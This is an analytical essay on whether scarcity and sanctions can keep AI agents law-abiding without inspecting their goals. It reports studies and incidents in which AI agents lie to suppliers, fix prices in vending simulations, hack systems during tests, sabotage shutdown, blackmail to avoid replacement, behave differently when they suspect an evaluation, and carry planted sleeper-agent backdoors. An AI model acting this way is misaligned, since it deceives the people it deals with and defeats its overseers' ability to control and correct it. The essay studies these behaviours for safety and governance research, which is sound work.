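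An agent's reason for sharing still matters for the scarcity claim. Suppose a company learns from a simulation that its agent shares when energy is short, and then gives the agent a real computing budget. If the agent shared because it valued its own continuation, a real budget might have a similar effect. If it was playing the role of a generous castaway in a shipwreck story, it might behave differently when its instructions no longer resembled that story.

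Experiments can change whose survival is at stake instead of relying on models' statements about themselves. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gives advice on whether to replace an AI system with a new one. It plays the current system in one test and the proposed replacement in the other, with the same performance figures in both. If it recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, and replacing it when it plays the replacement, its advice depends on its role.

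This is better evidence than a model saying it wants to live. But the test can show that a model favours its assigned role, not why it does, since an actor with no wish to survive would also defend whichever character he was playing.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence but it has serious limitations, not that self-preservation is unlikely. One common limitation was that results from artificial settings may not carry over to real use.

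Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive from four groups but still stopped agents that ran out of energy. Transfers that kept another agent running rose by an average of only 0.5 per group, so this kind of help doesn't depend on an explicit order to survive. It could still depend on the story, because the agents knew that running out of energy would end their part in it.

### Prompts and the source of the norms

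Small changes to a prompt can affect behavior more than large changes in scarcity. Mohammadi and Yavari tested software that told agents they felt guilty and wanted to put things right after using the forbidden grid, and that they felt satisfied after helping or meeting others. In the scarce condition, these messages cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's grid use from 36 uses per run to 8.2. Moving from abundance to scarcity had raised it by only 11.3 uses per run.

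The timing of the messages also mattered. Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid 31.3 times per run without them, 6.9 times with them, and 20.8 times when the prompt instead warned the model in advance that it would feel guilty. Some agents given this warning planned to take the power first and make amends later.

A prompt can also suggest the behaviour researchers are looking for. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests models under threat by making them choose between two actions. Models must also give the "superficial thoughts" they would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. A model that describes a secret plan may be hiding something, or may be giving the kind of answer the prompt suggests.

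The researchers also supplied most of the rules. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, they wrote the ban into the prompt, so the agents only had to choose whether to obey it. In *The Energy Society*, software collected every payment, and no agent could refuse to pay for its tokens. Hansen and colleagues tested one harmful action that no rule forbade, by letting agents spend 10 units to make a question worthless. Only one agent did this, four times. But doing so used up a turn, and eleven other questions were still available, so the agents had little reason to try it.

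Promises in *AI Agent Economics* come closest to a norm that agents upheld themselves. The software ran the elections but didn't make leaders keep their word. Across all the groups, Zhang and Shang counted 15 promises of puzzles that leaders kept and 2 that they clearly broke. Most of the others were never clearly tested, for example because the candidate lost. One leader admitted breaking a promise in a message to the agent it had let down. On 18 occasions, agents admitted some failure and stayed out of the next election.

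Voters could replace a leader who broke a promise, so self-interest may explain some of this honesty. The models may also have learned from human text that promises matter. The threat of running out of energy is a less likely explanation, because leaders kept 9 of the 15 promises in groups where agents without energy could carry on as before.

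## AI agents in real businesses and networks

If the scarcity claim is right, an AI agent running a business should spend carefully and obey the law, because fines and lost customers could make the business fail. Since 2025, researchers have let agents run real and simulated shops. The agents in real shops mostly lost money by being too generous, while those in simulations fixed prices and lied.

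### Shops run by Claude

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude's instructions warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The warning didn't make the agent, nicknamed Claudius, careful with money. Its customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

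In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and let Claudius see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which set sales targets and had to approve spending. By December, weeks with losses had largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Anthropic doubted that the chief executive deserved the credit. The chief executive approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

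Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, the agent's trained disposition mattered more than its limited budget.

The agents also came close to breaking the law, apparently out of ignorance. An employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead. The chief executive cancelled the deal after a colleague told them about a 1958 law that bans such contracts in the United States. Claudius also offered a security guard job at 10 dollars an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to someone who had reported shoplifting. It backed off when an employee pointed out that the wage was too low. Nobody threatened the agents with a penalty in either case, so their training explains their obedience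 better than scarcity does.

Other real businesses have had mixed results. *The Wall Street Journal* let Claude run a kiosk in its newsroom with 1,000 dollars. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines with more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives their total sales as over 14,000 dollars but doesn't give their profits. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, the best models could run a real machine at a profit by the end of 2025.

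Andon Labs set a harder task in April 2026, when it gave an agent called Luna 100,000 dollars to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months, just over 60,000 dollars remained and the shop had taken in about 20,000. Luna charged 48 dollars for a book that normally sells for 25. It was lenient with its human staff, and Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees checked this themselves.

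Luna didn't reliably enforce its own rules either. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its policies and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Lab staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. They also receive an alert when Luna breaks its instructions, and say they would override an illegal or unethical decision. The lab therefore acts as an outside enforcer, though so far it has mainly corrected carelessness rather than greed.

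### A simulated year of vending

Greed is easier to find in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs (Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*). But every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on a tangent, and it rarely recovered. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so their conduct is better evidence of how they pursue profit.

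Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the rules of the current version. An agent starts with 500 dollars and pays 2 dollars a day for its machine's location. If it misses this payment for more than ten days in a row, its run ends. Its instructions say that Andon Labs will judge it solely on its bank balance after a year. In the Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on outside tests of the model Claude Mythos Preview, adds that the Arena's instructions threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

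These agents have scarce money, rivals and a clear goal, but they face little enforcement. When one agent complained to management about another's conduct, it got an automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

The table gives each model's average balance after a year of running a machine alone. Most of the figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column covers conduct in both versions. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

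| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a cartel in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Never colluded, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
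| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices and lied to customers about refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and never accepted an offer to collude |

Every model faced the same rules, but the models behaved differently, which counts against the black-box claim. Misconduct also had no simple relation to profit. The most profitable model never lied, the second most profitable did, and the one with the lowest balance in the table was honest about prices.

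Refusing refunds seems to have gained the agents little. Across six Arena games, Claude Opus 5 paid customers 8.54 dollars in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid 655 dollars and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about 109 dollars a game, little more than 1 per cent of what it made on average when it ran a machine alone. But in one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund requests because there was no clear penalty. An agent that cares only about its balance will withhold even a small refund if it faces no penalty. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 offered a customer a refund of 3.50 dollars and then decided not to pay it. If the fine for withholding that refund were 20 dollars, such an agent would do better to pay whenever it thought the chance of being fined was above 17.5 per cent.

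Some evidence suggests that the prospect of punishment can restrain these agents. Claude Opus 4.8 knew that other agents could report it for unfair behaviour. In one case it declined to collude because this was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes its refusals to fear of consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. In another case, Opus 4.8 decided that nobody would treat coordinating prices as a breach, so it joined a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. This fits premise 4, since in these two cases the agent colluded only when it expected no sanction. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

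The cartels' own norms conflicted with existing ones, because price-fixing is illegal. Opus 4.8 threatened other agents with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices. But agents didn't always follow these norms. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one.

Another model, Claude Fable 5, called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in separate business simulations, the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a difference this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model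 avoids offences that are easy to detect, which would fit premise 4, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

Changes in training may have affected conduct more than anything in the simulation. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that Anthropic took account of the collusion and deception by Opus 4.6 when it trained Opus 4.8, which then deceived others less. Opus 4.8 still formed some cartels, and Opus 5 proposed or joined one in every Arena game. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

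These results may not carry over to real businesses, because the models often identify their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. In July 2026, the same model was running Luna's shop when an employee opened 91 minutes late, and it recorded this as "no issue". Someone who had seen Fable 5 only in the simulation would probably have expected a much harsher boss. But the model also had different instructions and human oversight in the shop, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

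### Higher prices without an agreement

The agents in Vending-Bench formed cartels by sending messages, which an investigator could read. Pricing software can raise prices without any messages. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, so each makes 100 euros. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and the other is slow to respond, the first might sell 1,500 litres and make 120 euros. But if the other station's software matches the cut within minutes, the first still sells about 1,000 litres and makes only 80 euros. Neither station gains by cutting its price, so both keep it high.

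The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), they found that stations with competitors nearby earned higher margins after adopting the software, while stations without competitors didn't. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, not just by helping stations predict demand. The economists had no list of the stations using the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

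Competition law generally bans agreements to fix prices, but not high prices that rivals reach independently. The stations may therefore have broken no law, even though their customers paid more, as they would have under a cartel. Premises 3 and 4 of the scarcity claim suggest that rivalry will lead agents to follow existing norms. Here, rivals that could quickly retaliate against each other settled on higher prices, which complied with the wording of an existing norm but defeated its purpose.

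### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Such unauthorised access is illegal and breaks industry norms. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

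If METR is right, a shortage of money or computing power wasn't the main cause. A defender of the scarcity claim could call a good score a scarce resource, but by that standard almost anything an agent wants would be scarce. The case is still evidence against relying on existing norms to restrain agents, because these agents were able to understand the rules and broke them anyway.

The scarcity claim fails only if the agents make a lasting gain, and it is less clear that the break-in meets that test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then acted as an enforcer and moved to contain them, but this was a week after the attack. It isn't obvious that the agents gained anything they could keep.

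Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked government websites. In October, Anthropic's models tried to access government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. These reports can't show how often agents break rules, because the news doesn't cover agents that stop at the limits of their permission or breaches that nobody detects. The tests also put agents in situations where ordinary users might rarely place them.

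### Enforcement against developers

Developers were often the first to act after these incidents. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, the company paused training and other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A pause stops an agent, but the company can end the pause whenever it chooses and loses business to rivals while it lasts.

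On 29 September, the heads of several large technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as self-regulatory. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Signing is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that broke it would risk mainly its reputation, which is a weak sanction if breaking the accord lets the company overtake its competitors.

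The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can do more. News of its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic came the next day, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The FTC had begun the investigation in the summer. Two weeks after confirming it, the FTC issued subpoenas to both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

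The subpoenas are each more than 50 pages long and demand records of safety incidents and safeguards, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC sent them three months after the attack on Hugging Face. It also plans to question senior executives under oath, and it can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in security tests that lead to hacks.

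It makes sense that all of these measures apply to companies, because a company has money to lose, executives who can testify and a reputation with its customers. The agents have none of these unless the law gives them property and legal standing. A fine of 10 million dollars is a credible sanction against OpenAI, but the agent that caused it loses nothing directly, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a court imposes the fine.

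External regulation currently reaches an agent in two steps. The regulator gives the developer a reason to prevent breaches, and the developer then has to change the agent's training, restrict what it can do or switch it off. The first step works much as the scarcity claim describes, since companies have scarce resources to lose. The second depends on the developer's ability to control the agent. Strong enough restrictions can work without any knowledge of the agent's internals, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

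## Whether an agent's internals can be ignored

A fine on a developer affects its AI agents only indirectly, so Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to penalise the agents themselves. They also make the fullest case for the black-box claim, arguing that such penalties would work even if nobody knew the agents' goals.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030. A householder lets her AI assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because a defence contractor's network has been used by hers without permission. Some of the AIs have stopped running, the rest deny responsibility, and nobody can say how many agents there were.

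To hold a person responsible, a court has to link each AI's actions to a human owner or user, which Arbel and colleagues call *thin identity*. To deter the AIs themselves, it also has to work out which of them act together toward the same goals, which they call *thick identity*. They compare this to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will even confess to Betty's crimes, and the court has to punish both.

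Their solution is the *A-corp*, short for "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and its owners would have to identify themselves. An AI manager would hold a digital key, and any action signed with the key would count as the A-corp's. The manager could also give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to 100 dollars. If one of them caused harm, the court could take money from the A-corp without working out which copy was to blame.

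Under what Arbel and colleagues call the *resource constraint thesis*, AIs would have a reason to avoid losing resources, because an agent needs them for any goal and can't run at all without computing power. Writers on instrumental convergence usually treat this need as a source of danger, but Arbel and colleagues see it as a means of control, since anyone who can take away an agent's resources can influence what it does.

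They expect incentives to be the main reason that managers share control of an A-corp only with AIs that have the same goals. A manager that gives full control to an AI with different goals will probably lose the A-corp's money, either because the newcomer spends it or because a court seizes it after the newcomer breaks the law. In one example, one copy of a model has to book a flight to Istanbul and another copy has to book one to Copenhagen. The first copy controls the A-corp and doesn't know how far to trust the second, so it might let the second copy only look up cars to the airport.

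Some managers will misjudge, and their AIs will race to spend the money on conflicting goals until the A-corp can't pay for computing power and closes. Arbel and colleagues expect this selection to leave A-corps that act like single agents with steady goals. These would take care not to cause harm, because paying damages would use up resources they need. Officials wouldn't have to know what the AIs wanted, or even how many there were.

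But internals still matter under this scheme, because the AI manager would have to judge them. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an AI might examine its own goals and infer that an exact copy shares them. As they point out, even this can fail. If an AI wants to be the one that helps the user, each of its copies will want the money for itself.

### What a fine assumes about an agent

One objection to the A-corp is that fines work on people because people have desires and fears, which AIs may lack. Arbel and colleagues reply that they need only assume that AIs behave in ways that tend to bring about particular results. They use "wants" to describe an AI's behaviour, and say that this "does not involve any peeking inside the black box". They note that even *E. coli* bacteria change course towards nutrients and away from toxins. They also built an online simulation in which readers can watch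 language models respond to changing legal penalties.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a conscious being can respond to incentives, but an agent's response to a fine still depends on its internals. To be deterred by a fine that a court might impose next year, an agent has to know about the law, estimate its chance of being caught, see that losing money would hinder its goal, and give some weight to what happens next year. A bacterium can't do these things, so no fine would deter it. When defenders of the scarcity claim call an agent "rational" or "patient", or say that it "minds losing resources", they are describing its internals. Becker's random buyers needed none of these qualities, because a budget limits what buyers can purchase even if they never think about it.

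Patience alone can determine whether an agent follows a norm, as it did for the tenant who waited her turn at a discount factor of 0.9 but jumped the queue at 0.5. Agents also differ in what they treat as a loss. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour by AI systems, tested whether models would let someone shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 trials. It resisted less when the instructions told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said that this was their only copy and they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. If so, a threat to shut down one copy would affect some models much more than others.

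A defender could reply that patience is itself a pattern of behaviour, so an observer can learn about it without looking inside the agent. This works as long as conditions stay similar. If they change, the observer needs some reason to think the pattern will continue, and the agent's past behaviour may not provide one.

### Two agents and one fine

Suppose that breaking a rule gains an agent 4, and that it has to pay a fine of 10 at once if it is caught. One agent is indifferent to rules and cares only about gains and fines. The other also counts the breach itself as a cost of 3, much as a person might feel ashamed of cheating even if nobody found out. The table shows what each expects to gain or lose by breaking the rule:

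| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Indifferent agent | Agent that counts the breach as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | −1, so it complies | −4, so it complies |
| 20% | 2 | +2, so it breaks the rule | −1, so it complies |
| 5% | 0.5 | +3.5, so it breaks the rule | +0.5, so it breaks the rule |

The indifferent agent complies whenever the chance of detection is above 40 per cent, and the other agent complies whenever it is above 10 per cent. If the authorities can keep detection above 40 per cent, they don't need to know which agent they are dealing with. This part of the black-box claim is sound, and it explains why strict laws made most of the models that shared a lake behave more alike.

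An agent's good behaviour under strict enforcement is no evidence of how it will behave under weak enforcement. An inspector who watches both agents for a thousand days at 50 per cent detection sees each of them obey every day. If she began by thinking that a given agent was equally likely to be either kind, she should still think so. When budget cuts then reduce detection to 20 per cent, one agent starts breaking the rule and the other doesn't, and she couldn't have predicted which from her records.

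She could raise the fine instead. At 20 per cent detection, any fine above 20 would deter the indifferent agent. But Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owners of an A-corp would usually lose no more than they had invested in it. An A-corp with assets of 15 can't pay more than 15, so its expected loss is at most 3 and it would still gain by breaking the rule. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue the owners of underfunded A-corps, and would extend owners' liability further if experience showed a need. Holding owners liable would give people a stronger reason to control their AIs, so the problem of control would partly return to them.

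Selection doesn't guarantee lawful conduct either. It removes A-corps that waste money, and breaking the law is wasteful only when enforcement is strong. At 50 per cent detection, the indifferent agent would lose an average of 1 each time it broke the rule, so lawbreakers would gradually disappear. At 20 per cent, it would gain an average of 2, so A-corps run by such agents would grow faster than law-abiding ones. Selection would favour steady goals in both cases, but lawful conduct only in the first.

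### Obeying until it is strong

An agent can also lower its chance of punishment by becoming stronger. AI safety researchers worry about a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it has enough power to pursue other goals. In the example, the indifferent agent would comply while its chance of having to pay was 50 per cent and stop once it was strong enough to reduce this to 20 per cent. The A-corp might even make this easier by letting an AI build up wealth legally.

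Arbel and colleagues have several replies. AIs would acquire resources anyway, and with A-corps they would do it where courts can watch them and confiscate their property. Steady legal earnings would make rebellion less attractive. Other A-corps would benefit from trade and order, so they would help stop an AI that threatened them. Because AI managers would need to detect disloyal AIs in their own companies, they would develop monitoring tools that people could also use. Arbel and colleagues accept that this would not completely solve the alignment problem.

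The first reply assumes that courts could still confiscate the property, but a treacherous turn would put that in doubt. The reply about other A-corps is more promising, but it depends on which models run them. If 60 out of 100 A-corps ran on the same model and that model had a hidden goal, many of the defenders might join the rebellion. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could require developers to train models in different ways so that AIs don't all have the same goals. This is a sensible precaution, but it regulates the agents' internals. The monitoring tools would do so too if they worked by identifying disloyal AIs.

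### When others need to read the agent

In the cases so far, other people punish an agent for what it did. But sometimes an agent gains from keeping a norm only if others can tell in advance what it will do. The philosopher David Gauthier analysed this situation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), using a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, so nobody can punish a cheat later.

In Ann and Bob's game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A *straightforward maximiser* never cooperates, because she gets more by cheating whatever the other player does. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate and cheats everyone else. If all players could tell which kind of maximiser they were facing, constrained maximisers would get 3 when they met each other, while straightforward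 maximisers would never get more than 1.

Gauthier accepted that people can read one another only partly. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and otherwise both cheat. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one 20 per cent of the time. The constrained maximisers then average 1.7 per meeting and the straightforward ones 1.4. But if players can only guess, both figures are 50 per cent and the averages are 1.25 and 2, so an agent benefits from keeping the norm only when others can tell who keeps it.

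Agents can therefore benefit from keeping norms when willing partners are scarce, as the scarcity claim predicts, but only if people know something about the agents' internals. An agent that only seemed to be a constrained maximiser would do even better than a real one. A person who intends to cheat may give herself away, but a language model might sound equally trustworthy whether or not it is about to cheat.

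AI agents might also be able to offer better proof than people can. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz imagined a game in which each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. One player might submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, cheat". If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits something else, that player gets at most 1, because the other's program detects the difference and cheats. Cooperation is then an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and have no reputations to protect.

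Tennenholtz's program is fragile, since one extra space in the code would make two otherwise identical programs cheat each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will too, even if its code is different. Both approaches require the programs to read each other's code. That would be hard with today's language models, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a short program. An agent would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code it was running.

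### Predicting norms and being bound by them

An agent also needs certain abilities to follow existing norms. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, defines *normative competence* as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust future actions. A competent agent has to predict how its community would judge an action and how likely punishment is, then change its plans accordingly.

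Their theory assumes only that agents are rational and pursue their own interests, which initially seems to support the black-box claim. It explains what would lead such agents to punish the same things. An institution, such as a court or the shared opinion of a village, classifies some actions as wrong. If enough members punish those actions, others avoid them. But this works on an agent only if the agent can follow the classifications, and a list of rules is not enough for that.

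In one example, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges the retailer to stop buying from a supplier accused of unfair labour practices. In another version, the supplier has opposed the official's re-election. The retailer's instructions cover price, quality and reliability, but not either of these cases. A competent agent would have to judge whether its community would approve of a boycott, and whether anyone would punish the retailer for joining or refusing.

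Hadfield and colleagues also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. Suppose a firm can gain 6 by breaking a contract, but its ten trading partners would then refuse to deal with it, and it would lose 1 for each. The firm keeps the contract because it would lose 10 by breaking it. If AI agents that ignore the firm's reputation replace five of those partners, it would lose only 5, so it breaks the contract. AI agents could therefore weaken existing norms without breaking any themselves.

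Competence doesn't make an agent obedient. Hadfield and colleagues distinguish competence from *normative compliance*, which is principled adherence to a community's rules. Competence can even make an indifferent agent behave worse. If the true chance of detection is 20 per cent but the agent thinks it is 50, it complies by mistake, and a better prediction would lead it to break the rule. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want AI agents to have something like what Adam Smith called the "impartial spectator", an imaginary observer who judges our conduct. Smith's moral person avoids deserving blame even when nobody will blame her. In the example of the fine, she is the agent that counts the breach itself as bad.

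*Reading the Room* (2026), which examines normative competence in language models, cites *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), in which Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield study how agents might learn whether a group enforces its rules. They discuss "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. For instance, the tenants might insist on blue ink for the sign-up sheet. A newcomer who sees them object to black ink can infer that they would also object to queue-jumping. But if someone uses black ink and nobody objects, an indifferent newcomer may conclude that jumping the queue is safe.

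Other researchers would build respect for law into the agent. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, describe three ways law might influence a decision. It might change what an agent prefers, change what it expects to happen, or determine which of its preferences apply in a given context. They choose the third. Their example is a self-driving car that should normally stay in its lane when the centre line is solid, but may have to cross the line to let an emergency vehicle pass. A car that ranked its options the same way in every context would choose badly in one of these situations, even though the same traffic law applied to it.

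Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that current language models can't be bound by norms at all. To be bound by norms, in Sarma's view, an agent must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade for anything else, and must be able to stop at them even when carrying on would score higher. Developers commonly train models by combining people's judgements of accuracy, politeness and safety into one score and adjusting the model to raise it. Sarma concludes that such a model will give up accuracy for a large enough gain in politeness or safety.

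By this standard, even the better-behaved agent in the example of the fine isn't bound by the rule. At 20 per cent detection, it complies when a breach gains 4, but if the gain rises to 6, it expects 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 from breaking the rule, so it breaks it. Sarma would say that the agent has only a strong preference, which people must manage from outside. This supports the part of the scarcity claim about external regulation, but Sarma's argument for it is based on how the systems work internally.

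The argument is weakest in its step from training to use. Training adjusts a model to raise a score, but the finished model doesn't usually calculate that score when it writes an answer. Sarma accepts something similar about people, whose minds evolved through selection for reproduction but don't constantly calculate how to have more descendants. Trained networks might likewise contain mechanisms that stop them at a boundary. Sarma holds that observing a system from outside can show that it lacks such a mechanism, but that good behaviour can never prove that it has one.

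### What inspection has found

To test whether they can detect hidden goals, researchers have planted them in models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Anyone who had tested the models only with the earlier date would have thought them safe, like the inspector who saw her agents only under strict enforcement. A follow-up by Anthropic researchers, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), reports that measurements of the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, though goals that nobody planted may be harder to detect.

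In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and failed. This suggests that inspection helps, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

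Varied tests of a model's behaviour can reveal a lot about its internals, sometimes more than examining them does. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that they wouldn't admit to when asked directly. The investigator did best with tools for questioning a model in many different ways, although tools for examining its internals sometimes helped. This is good news for regulators, but it doesn't show that they can ignore an agent's goals, since the investigator's task was to discover them.

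Such tests become less reliable if models recognise them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to tell the two apart.

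Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 7 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't control what the model believed, so something else may have influenced both its belief and its behaviour. Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In a simulated shop, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

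Two other studies from 2025 provide stronger evidence because they changed how aware the models were of being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested. Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

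The inspector could try to tell her two agents apart by staging a situation in which the chance of detection seems to be 20 per cent. But suppose the indifferent agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the situation is a test, and that she would be certain to catch a violation if it were. It then estimates the overall chance of detection at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 per cent. That is above its threshold of 40 per cent, so it complies and passes. To interpret the result, she would have to find out whether the agent suspected a test, which is another fact about its internals.
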